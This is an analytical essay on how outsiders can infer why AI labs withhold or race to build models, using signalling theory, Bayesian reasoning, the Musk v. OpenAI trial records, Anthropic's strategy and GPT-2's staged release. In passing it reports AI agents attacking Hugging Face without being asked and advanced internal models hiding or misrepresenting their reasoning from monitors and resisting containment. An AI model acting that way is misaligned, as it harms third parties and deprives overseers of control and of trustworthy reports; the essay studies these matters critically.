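Quek points out that most real signals combine several of these, as a withheld model does. Its training cost doesn't count as a signal, since the lab would have spent that money anyway. The lost sales are an installment cost that grows every month. If the lab has also announced conditions for a release, it has tied its hands to some extent.

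Quek notes that installment costs have a weakness as signals, because the sender may stop incurring them. A lab can usually end a restriction whenever it likes, so announcing one proves little, and the evidence builds up only over the months it stays in place. Quek suggests supporting such signals by tying hands. A lab could do this with a pause pledge, a promise to stop training or releasing models if stated safety conditions are not met. But the pledge ties the lab's hands only if customers, employees or courts would penalize the lab for breaking it.

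A company's reducible costs are the hardest to interpret. Research into how models work may make them both safer and easier to sell, so a lab that expected higher sales would fund the research even if it did not care about safety.

Quek tested how people respond to the four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory and had incurred, or would incur, a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. For three of the kinds, a cost of 10 made the threat more credible than no cost did, but a cost of 2 did not. Reducible costs made it more credible even at 2.

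These experiments measured whether people believe a signal, not whether they are right to. In an earlier experiment by Quek, participants with more resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, so the signal contained real information, but the people receiving it were equally likely to give way with or without it. Quek also told participants exactly how costly each signal was, whereas outsiders judging an AI lab have to guess. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about these costs differently from governments or from firms elsewhere, and that some signals are unintentional. A lab that delays a model because its engineers are behind schedule may appear to be showing restraint.

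### What each motive predicts

Even when people outside a lab don't know the cost, they can tell its possible motives apart by watching what it does when circumstances change. If a lab restricts a model only because it lacks chips, the restriction should end soon after the chips arrive. The table shows what an observer would expect to see if each motive were the lab's only one.

| Motive for restricting a model | Compute becomes plentiful | A rival releases an equal model | Safeguards improve | Nobody is watching | The restriction costs more money |
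|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | No change | May ease, because withholding now prevents less misuse | Eases | The lab takes the same care with internal and unannounced models | Holds until the cost is very high |
| Scarce compute | Ends | Little change until more chips arrive | No change | The lab still limits use, but has no need to talk of danger | The lab finds chips or serves the highest bidders |
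| Publicity | No change | Ends, because the model is no longer unique | Little change unless a release would attract more attention | No restriction | Ends once the attention is worth less than the lost sales |
| Preventing copying | No change | Eases, because rivals have less to copy | Eases only if the safeguards stop copying | The lab guards outputs but lets its own staff use the model freely | Holds while the lead is worth more than the lost sales |
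| Denying rivals the use of the model | No change | Ends, because rivals can use the other model | No change | The lab quietly refuses competitors and serves other customers | Holds while the lead is worth more than the lost sales |
| Official pressure or liability | No change | Holds until officials or lawyers agree to a release | Eases if officials or lawyers accept the safeguards | The lab takes care only where it could face penalties | Holds while the expected penalty is larger |

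Some columns separate the motives much better than others. A rival's release is a poor test of caution against publicity, since a lab with either motive would be expected to ease its restriction. It is a better test if the lab said it feared the model would act without permission, because a rival's release doesn't reduce that danger. Rising costs are also hard to use as a test, because any lab will ease its restriction if they get high enough, and an observer would need to know roughly how high that is under each motive.

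An increase in available compute is a sharper test, because only the shortage explanation predicts that the restriction will then end. An improvement in safeguards is also a useful test. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards, on 9 June 2026. A cautious lab would be expected to do that, but in the two months before the release the company could also have obtained more chips, or the publicity could have faded. The release therefore distinguishes between the explanations only if an observer can establish whether safeguards, chip supply or publicity changed, and when.

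The table covers each motive in isolation, though a lab may well have several. If the chips arrive and the restriction stays, the shortage was not the only reason for it, but may still have been one.

### How much an observation should change a belief

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. An observer updates a belief by multiplying its odds by this ratio.

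Suppose an observer thinks caution and scarce compute are equally likely to explain a restricted model, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that a cautious lab and a lab short of compute would each restrict a model like this with probability 0.8, a number invented for illustration. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. The restriction gives the observer no reason to favour either explanation, however many articles they read about it.

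A year later the lab opens a large data centre, and the restriction stays in place for another six months. The observer gives this a probability of 0.5 if the lab was cautious, since a cautious lab might have finished its safeguards by then, and 0.1 if it was merely short of compute. The ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the odds of caution rise from 1:1 to 5:1, and the probability rises from 50% to 5/6, or about 83%.

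The observation had at most a 50% chance of occurring under the explanation it supports. It still counts as evidence because it would have been much less likely under the other explanation.

A more distrustful observer, who at first gave caution only a 20% chance, would raise that to about 56% on the same evidence. Two people can therefore interpret every observation the same way and still disagree about a lab, although further evidence of the same kind should bring them closer.

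A third explanation can also change the result. Suppose the observer considers caution, scarce compute and publicity equally likely, and thinks a publicity-seeking lab would have had a 0.4 probability of keeping the restriction for those six months. The probability of caution then rises only from 33% to 50%, while publicity ends up at 40% and scarce compute at 10%. The new data centre provided strong evidence against scarce compute but almost none against publicity. Critics and defenders of a lab often refute one rival explanation and then write as if they had refuted them all.

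Observers can multiply the likelihood ratios of several observations only if the observations are independent. Two independent observations, each with a ratio of 5, would move even odds to 25 to 1, or a probability of about 96%. Two newspaper reports of the same leaked memo count as one observation.

### Where inferences about motive go wrong

The probabilities in such a calculation are guesses, and an observer can easily choose them after learning what happened, so the observer should write down the predictions and their probabilities before examining the records. The choice of cases can be biased too, since an admirer of a lab can list the models it held back while a critic lists the ones it rushed out, and both lists may be accurate. A fair sample would include every release decision over a fixed period, along with internal proposals for a delay that executives rejected. Outsiders almost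 never hear of rejected proposals, though these would reveal more about a lab's priorities than the delays it chose to announce.

Labs can make a similar mistake with their own tests. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised this concern about the system card for Claude 4. Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to steer the training. Nostalgebraist suspects that it also had an unstated rule to keep going until enough of the tests came out well. Under such a rule, any model Anthropic released would have passed most of the tests, so the passes would not be evidence that the tests could ever have blocked a release. A lab could avoid this problem by writing down in advance which results would block a release and how many attempts it allows itself, and by keeping some tests away from the people who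 train the model.

Hindsight especially distorts judgements about how much a lab sacrificed. Anthropic held back an early Claude in 2022, out of fear of an arms race according to Amodei's account in NDTV. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports his claim that the company lost the lead in consumer AI as a result. But the strength of a decision as evidence of motives depends on the loss the lab expected at the time, and Anthropic made this one before ChatGPT had shown how large the market was. By the same rule, it would be unfair to criticise a lab for fearing a model just because it turned out to be harmless, since the lab may have had good reason for the fear. Sales forecasts, risk estimates and board minutes dated before the outcome would show what executives expected.

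Some safety measures also bring commercial benefits that offset their cost. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond in a similar way. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Both claims can be true, so an auditor would have to subtract the gains from the losses to work out what a decision cost. That would require the company's own forecasts for hiring and sales with and without the safety measure.

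Amodei's observation makes it harder to use Anthropic's conduct as proof of sincerity. The "race to the top" is supposed to work by making safety profitable enough for rivals to copy. The better it succeeds, the less can be inferred about a lab's motives from its safety practices, since a company interested only in profit would adopt them too. The most informative decisions are those that leave the lab worse off even after every benefit to recruitment, sales and reputation is counted.

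Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its training delay in November 2026, but the essay announcing the delay also proposed legislation, which investors might have liked or disliked for their own reasons. Comparing minute-by-minute prices with those of similar companies could help separate the effect of the announcement from that of other news that day. However, Anthropic's shares had been trading for so short a time that it would be hard to say what a normal day looked like. The best evidence that executives wanted the rise would be a message or board paper from before the announcement in which they discussed its likely effect on the shares.

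Nearly all of these remedies require material from inside the company, as does checking any restraint that outsiders cannot see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release. Such tests miss how the company uses the model internally in the preceding months and whether staff follow the company's safety procedures. Apollo, which tests AI models and is working towards becoming an embedded evaluator itself, recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees.

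In October 2026 Anthropic began to give this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as information about compute, would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. An outsider would need the information about compute to test whether a chip shortage explains a restricted release. An embedded evaluator could check the claim and publish the conclusion without the figures.

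METR had already seen some internal material in earlier reviews. For its review of a 2025 pilot risk report, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on a later report, also drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review. The existing documents are the most useful for judging motive, because their authors did not write them for an evaluator. Answers and interviews are closer to public statements, because the people giving them know who is asking.

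Under a new arrangement described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that both companies choose their own reviewers.

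A lab that picks its auditor can avoid the ones it expects to be harsh. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. That would remove one conflict of interest but still let the lab choose its evaluator. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a stricter proposal from Miles Brundage, whose organisation AVERI audited Google DeepMind without payment. He has suggested funding audits from an industry-wide pool, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select".

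METR's task is to assess risks, and nobody has asked it to find out why Anthropic made a particular decision. An evaluator could use mostly the same documents for both tasks, but METR's staff cannot see legally privileged information. That includes the advice of Anthropic's lawyers, where a fear of liability would most likely appear.

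## What founders, internal documents and employees say about building first

A court can make a company hand over papers that it would probably never show an evaluator. In 2024 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, sued OpenAI, which he had helped to found, and accused its leaders of turning a charity into a money-making venture. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The case revealed emails, text messages and diary entries from OpenAI's first years. Many of them deal with whether to build advanced AI before somebody else did, which the founders were discussing before the lab had a name.

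### OpenAI's founders and their fear of Google

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes this email along with Musk's later complaint about the "one mind to rule the world philosophy" of DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014.

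Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* summarises the plan Altman sent a month later, in which the lab would create the first general AI, use it to empower individuals, and make safety "a first-class requirement". In October Altman proposed a safety board, with himself and Musk as its first members, to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he planned bylaws requiring the lab to get its board's consent before releasing technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI's founders were therefore considering withholding dangerous systems while planning to build them first.

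Altman wrote these messages in private, before he had a company's reputation to protect. But he was also courting Musk as a donor, and by October he was asking him to commit $100 million. That gave Altman a reason to stress the danger from Google, whether or not he believed in it.

Musk's messages are better evidence, since he was not asking anyone for money. In December 2016 he told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up. He thought making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake because the "sense of urgency is not as high". His fear of DeepMind was probably real, and it made him want OpenAI to go faster. A founder worried mainly about careless development might have seen the lack of urgency as an advantage.

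Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's who later joined OpenAI's board, told him in February 2018 that a good future was very unlikely unless someone slowed Hassabis down. Musk doubted that he could do so in any meaningful way. He had already decided that Tesla had a better chance than OpenAI of becoming a counterweight to Google. Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, wrote that a lab that could not keep up but went on publishing its research might make things worse, because Google could copy any advance and use it at a larger scale.

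### A private plan to become less open

OpenAI's founders had discussed secrecy even earlier. In January 2016, a few weeks after the lab's launch, Musk forwarded an email from a critic who thought that giving AI away could increase the danger. Sutskever replied that the critic was worried about a sudden leap in AI's abilities. He wrote that if such a leap happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help unscrupulous people with enough hardware. As they got closer to building AI, it would "make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

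OpenAI (2024) published this exchange to show that Musk had never understood the mission as a promise to give away artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at most kinds of work. The main text of its post omits the end of Sutskever's sentence, where he said that sharing everything was still the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly the medium term. Musk had similarly told Altman that the "whole point" of the launch announcement, which spoke of benefiting humanity, was to attract top talent.

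The founders therefore had an unadvertised practical reason for being open at first and a safety reason for planning to stop. They had nothing to sell in January 2016, so lost sales cannot explain Sutskever's argument. Rivalry might explain it, since a lab that hopes to overtake Google also has reason to hide its methods, but he wrote about dangerous users and did not mention Google.

### Money, control and the 2026 trial

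OpenAI says its purely charitable phase ended in early 2017, when its leaders realised that AGI would take billions of dollars a year. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI has published, Sutskever estimated that the hardware could cost less than $10 billion in total. He, Brockman, Altman and Musk agreed that they needed a for-profit company but could not agree on who would control it. OpenAI says Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive.

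In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman. They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", which he feared Hassabis would get. They had worked with Altman for nearly two years and still could not tell what he wanted, so they asked him why he cared so much about being chief executive: "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it connect to your political goals?" They also admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their own decisions.

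The trial, which opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, added more personal evidence. Just days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, Brockman asked himself in his journal, "What will take me to $1B?" (Atkins, 2026, *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*). He testified that his stake in OpenAI was now worth almost $30 billion. He also said that he had once planned to give its nonprofit $100,000 but never did (The Indian Express, *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*). People have little reason to pose in a private journal, so the entry is good evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich. It is much weaker evidence that he wanted OpenAI to build AGI first for that reason, because he had been just as worried as Musk about an AGI dictatorship and could have had both motives.

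Altman told Musk in August 2018 that he was not in it for the money and did not expect to take shares, since he wanted to avoid conflicts of interest, though he might want some if OpenAI ended up building something valuable that was not AGI. In 2020 Musk objected to OpenAI giving Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Altman replied that OpenAI could not compete with Google's DeepMind without "many billions of dollars" and that Microsoft was the way to get them "with the least compromise". The aim of beating Google had now justified both a nonprofit in 2015 and a commercial deal with one of the largest companies in the world. Altman's consistency suggests that he was sincere, but an aim that can justify both arrangements does little to limit what a lab may do.

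Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the testimony most relevant to caution. She said under oath that Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she did not believe him, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. If she was right, Altman tried to bypass the kind of "second key" he had proposed in 2015. Murati now runs a competing lab, which may bias her account, but lying under oath carries a legal risk that lying in an interview does not. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that when Altman was asked about statements by Murati and other former employees, he repeatedly answered that he had not seen their testimony.

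None of this led to a finding about anyone's motives. In May a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* notes that the jury never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the founding mission. Musk said he would appeal.

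Musk and OpenAI each chose documents that helped their own case. Musk had launched a rival lab, xAI, in 2023, and OpenAI argued that this gave him a strong incentive to harm it in court, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. OpenAI wanted to show that Musk had been happy with a for-profit company as long as he ran it. Fear of DeepMind appears throughout both OpenAI's publications and the trial exhibits, so it is hard to dismiss as the result of one side's selection.

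### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they had come to distrust it, much as OpenAI's founders had distrusted Google. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic argued that safety researchers need frontier models to work on, because some dangers appear only in large models and some safety techniques work only on models that are capable enough, for instance, to criticise their own answers. The company did not claim to know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. If that turned out to be impossible, it saw its job as gathering the evidence and raising the alarm. It also wrote that it generally did not publish research that would make models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

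That is an argument for access to powerful models, which a lab can have without being ahead. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive also explains why he saw little sense in a pause in 2023. He says the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much, and compares studying them to doing human psychology on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". But if researchers can learn that much from existing models, the need for research material is no longer much of a reason to build stronger ones. Anthropic then has to rely more on its other reasons, which are its influence on rivals and the danger of leaving the field to somebody worse.

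Amodei sets out the argument from influence in his November essay. He says other companies can adopt a careful lab's safety techniques once it publishes them. The lab's good practices attract talented people, which pushes rivals to adopt similar practices, and its published analyses of risk help the public supervise the industry. Amodei claims that such a company could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. He denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

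He then concedes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which "can pull others upward with more force", and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that a lab in second place can still pull others upward, but with less force. These concessions are more believable than the rest of the essay because they weaken his case. They mean the same lead produces both the benefit and the harm, so he has to show that the benefit is larger, as in the entry condition from the race models.

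### Recruitment and the track record

Amodei describes the recruitment part of this theory in the most detail. When candidates accept a job because Anthropic is known for some responsible or positive practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

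Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the essay in December 2026. He likes this mechanism but suspects that it may spread false information. An applicant to Anthropic has to fit its culture, so they may praise a practice to get the job. A rival then hears that the practice matters more to recruits than it does. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway, and a rival might well adopt a sensible practice because of an exaggerated report. It would also have a reason to drop the practice later, when its hiring did not improve.

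Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies when he describes how this works, so outsiders cannot check his account. Anthropic could check it by recording candidates' reasons for applying before making them an offer, then seeing whether rivals were quicker to adopt the practices that candidates mentioned than the ones nobody mentioned.

In one publicly visible case of copying, Anthropic committed itself in September to giving embedded evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. This is how a race to the top should work, although OpenAI had another reason to act. That summer, a swarm of its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Mowshowitz says the labs are doing good things but have not delivered the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

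Competition for recruits can spread a safety practice between labs only if recruits value it enough to outweigh the burden on the lab. A published safety policy takes little effort and is easy for candidates to see, while slowing down is a large sacrifice and may put off people who want to work on the best models. When Anthropic hires safety-minded people away from a competitor, the competitor may take more interest in safety practices, but it also loses the employees who would have argued for them internally.

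Amodei also writes that "our track record validates the overall strategy", and he points to the revenue and commercial lead that Anthropic has given up. These sacrifices are evidence that the company is sincere but little evidence that its strategy works, since a lab could give up a great deal and still make the world more dangerous by speeding up AI development. Mowshowitz doubts the track record itself, because he thinks Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice.

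The developments Amodei reported in September do not look like a success for the strategy either. He said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors, and he named Anthropic among the companies where this was starting to happen. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had had incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe. Things might have been worse without Anthropic, but nobody can observe what would have happened, so the record cannot confirm that the strategy worked, even if it does not refute it.

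### What Anthropic told investors in 2023

About a month after *Core Views* appeared, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising deck in which Anthropic made a different kind of argument. The company wanted to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest of the day, for about $1 billion over 18 months. It told investors it believed the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards.

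The two documents are compatible, though critics often treat the forecast to investors as proof that the safety argument was a cover. Someone who fears careless AI and expects one group of companies to pull ahead for good has more reason to want a careful company in that group. But a founder interested only in money would have made investors the same forecast, so it is weak evidence for either motive.

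The deck is harder to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic stays near the front just to study powerful models and set a good example, because the company was offering investors a share in a lasting lead. That offer also fits poorly with Amodei's 2026 claim that the race to the top does not mean rushing to get there before others, although he wrote this three years later and Anthropic's position may have changed. A company that expects an early lead to become permanent has a strong incentive to speed up, so the forecast could have intensified the race even if Anthropic made it in good faith.

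The forecast has not clearly come true. In late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models much more capable than any on sale, so neither had left the other far behind.

### Two races at once

Mowshowitz's main objection is that by competing at the front, Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as well as towards better safety practices. He considers the best practices on offer "woefully inadequate". If he is right, reaching them sooner does little to make up for reaching superintelligence sooner. He also writes that Amodei admits to racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which goes further than Amodei's statement that being ahead accelerates the field.

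A careful lab could improve other labs' safety practices and still leave the world worse off by speeding up development. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each new generation of models has a 4% chance of causing a disaster, and that labs will build three generations before governments and safety researchers are ready. The total risk is then about 11.5%. If a careful lab joins and its example cuts the risk from each generation to 3%, but the extra competition leads labs to build five generations in the same period, the total rises to about 14%. If its example had cut the risk per generation to 2%, the total would have fallen to under 10%. Whether the careful lab helps therefore depends on both how good the copied practices are and how much development speeds up.

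Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree mostly about the quality of those practices. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and that market pressure towards good practice is much stronger than people realise. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he sees no argument from Amodei that the same approach will work for much more capable ones.

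Amodei's footnote gives critics another argument. If a lab can raise other labs' standards from second place, or from a tie for first, then the race to the top does not justify trying to lead. Amodei answers that the effect is weaker when a lab is behind. That is plausible, since recruits and customers pay more attention to a leading company, but he does not estimate how much weaker the effect is, or how much less a lab in second place would speed up the field.

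The most common defence of building first is that rivals will build the technology anyway. Amodei writes that not building it either deprives humanity of the benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers. Altman made a similar argument in a 2015 email, with Google as the danger. The argument can be correct each time and still do damage, because any newcomer who distrusts the leader can use it. Distrust of Google helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI led to the founding of Anthropic. Each founding added another serious competitor, which in most race models raises the risk for everyone. A founder who uses this argument should also account for the later founders who will use it to justify competing with him.

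Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. A yes would mean that Anthropic builds frontier models only because others do, while a no would mean that it also wants the benefits the models can bring. Amodei's essays suggest he would say no. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the benefits of AI. His interest in them is partly personal, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He states his wish for faster medical progress openly at the start of both essays, and it means that fear of worse developers is only part of why Anthropic builds.

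Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find that out in time. A lab whose income and influence depend on its next model is also badly placed to reach that conclusion, even if its leaders are honest.

### What employees and leavers report

Some people have left these labs because they no longer believed the safety argument. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who with Sutskever led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Later that month he joined Anthropic, so his criticism of OpenAI also suited his next employer.

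Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly when it came close to AGI. He refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticising the company, even though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares away. His willingness to lose that wealth is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but he could still be wrong about what executives want.

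Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in his farewell letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions, but he did not identify a model or a decision. The letter supports the claim that Anthropic's staff feel commercial or competitive pressure, which Amodei does not deny, but it cannot show how often the company gave in to that pressure.

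Current employees have more to lose by speaking, and many do so anonymously. According to Axios's sources, as reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), many employees no longer believe that OpenAI and Anthropic can safely release their newest internal models. In tests, these models have been hard or impossible to contain, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them or misrepresent it. Several employees felt their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

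People at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models publicly and keep them internal. A lab that did this would reduce misuse by outsiders, but it would be both withholding its best model and building first. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson also said the company might hold back even if that hurt the company, and cited its training delay. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

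Mills does not say how many of the sources work at each company, have left, or never worked at either. Worried people are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the report is poor evidence of what a typical employee thinks. But sources who still hold shares have a financial reason to keep quiet, so they are unlikely to have invented their fears.

Employees describe the danger in private much as their leaders do in public. In September Anthropic's alignment lead wrote on X that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". But the anonymous employees fear that executives will put profit first, while the executives say they will accept the cost of holding back. The employees' prediction carries some weight because they know the executives, but Mills's sources do not describe a particular release in which an executive overruled a safety objection for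 money. Murati's testimony comes closer because it concerns one model and one safety board, but it does not establish why Altman would have wanted to skip the review.

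## Models withheld between 2019 and 2023

Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, the weights of GPT-3 and the technical details of GPT-4, while Anthropic kept its first Claude off the market. These cases are over, so they are easier to judge than those of the models that worry employees today, which are still inside the labs. Nobody yet knows what the companies will do with those models. In each older case, an observer can compare what the lab did with what it would probably have done under each proposed motive.

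### GPT-2 and the first staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, that could continue a prompt for a page or more in fairly coherent prose. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

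OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. In February 2019 it promised only to discuss the strategy again within six months. It adopted a staged release in May and released the full model in November.

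| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | What OpenAI published or shared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | The technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | A large set of sample outputs; the bigger models went to selected partners |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the release and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

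OpenAI's first posts listed the three smaller models as having 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and its later posts use the figures in the table.

Many researchers objected straight away. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reported that the reaction among academics who study language was largely negative, and that critics saw no reason to withhold the model except to generate media hype. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its work harder to reproduce, and Mark Riedl called the decision a "win-win-win" for the lab.

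In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Lowe described how withholding the model could have worked as a publicity scheme. News outlets prefer stories about dangerous AI, OpenAI had given journalists access to the model, and a nonprofit can turn attention into donations. Lowe, a former OpenAI intern, believed the lab's stated reason for withholding GPT-2 because he knew many of the people involved, but he acknowledged that everyone else had to take the lab's word for it.

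OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, replied that the developers of AGI would need examples of how earlier labs had handled risky research, and that somebody had to set those examples (MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). Eric Zelikman, then a student at Stanford, had defended OpenAI on similar grounds in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He thought that the field should practise on a model with limited dangers, and that refusing outright to release it drew more attention than a delay would. If Clark and Zelikman are right, OpenAI needed publicity for the experiment to work, so evidence that it wanted attention would not show that its fear was insincere.

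Zelikman also expected a copy to appear online within months. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and researchers at Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, built an open-source copy of GPT-2. He told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model delayed work on countermeasures more than it delayed copies, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for identifying the text they produced.

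Some other developers followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the largest versions of Grover, a similar model. AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own model. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

### Which motives fit the GPT-2 release

A shortage of compute cannot explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-2. People who download a model run it on their own machines, so publishing the weights would have used almost none of OpenAI's capacity. A wish to prevent copying explains the decision a little better, since OpenAI also withheld its data and training code, but it described the model's size and how it worked in a paper that competitors could read.

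Fear of misuse explains the first months of OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model better than the last. In August 2019, OpenAI wrote that a useful detector of machine-written text would probably have to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The detector it published in November caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone. It released the full model that month anyway, which suggests it was not waiting for a detector that met its standard.

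OpenAI had other reasons to release the full GPT-2 model. Its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the full model scored 6.91 against 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing it seemed to add little danger. Other developers had also released larger models since August, which weakened the case for withholding GPT-2 at all, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to provide a complete test case. The wish to set a precedent, which OpenAI had stated in its first announcement, gives a lab more reason to do that than a fear of misuse or a need for compute.

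OpenAI may still have withheld the model for publicity. Each of the four releases gave reporters something to write about, and the February announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. But OpenAI also arranged for four universities and research centres to study bias, detection, disinformation and extremist uses, which it didn't need to do just to get headlines. It had no product to sell, so it lost no sales by waiting, but it did anger researchers it might have wanted to hire. The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was sincere, and no stronger as evidence of a publicity stunt.

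### What the absence of misuse can show

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no instances of either. Critics could take this as proof that the danger had been an excuse for withholding the model.

The finding is little evidence of what OpenAI believed in February, when nobody had watched people use such a model. It also covers a period when the public could download only the smaller versions from OpenAI, so there would be little misuse to find if the restriction worked. The monitoring was not good enough to rule out misuse, because GPT-2's text was hard to recognise and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Even if nobody had been caught misusing GPT-2, one of OpenAI's partners, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could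 adapt it to produce propaganda for four ideologies.

Suppose that an insincere lab would have had an 80% chance of finding no strong evidence of misuse by November, and a sincere one 70%, since a lab is somewhat more likely to fear misuse when the risk is real. These numbers are invented, but any plausible pair would also be close together. After the lab found no strong evidence, an observer would lower the probability that it was sincere from 50% to about 47%.

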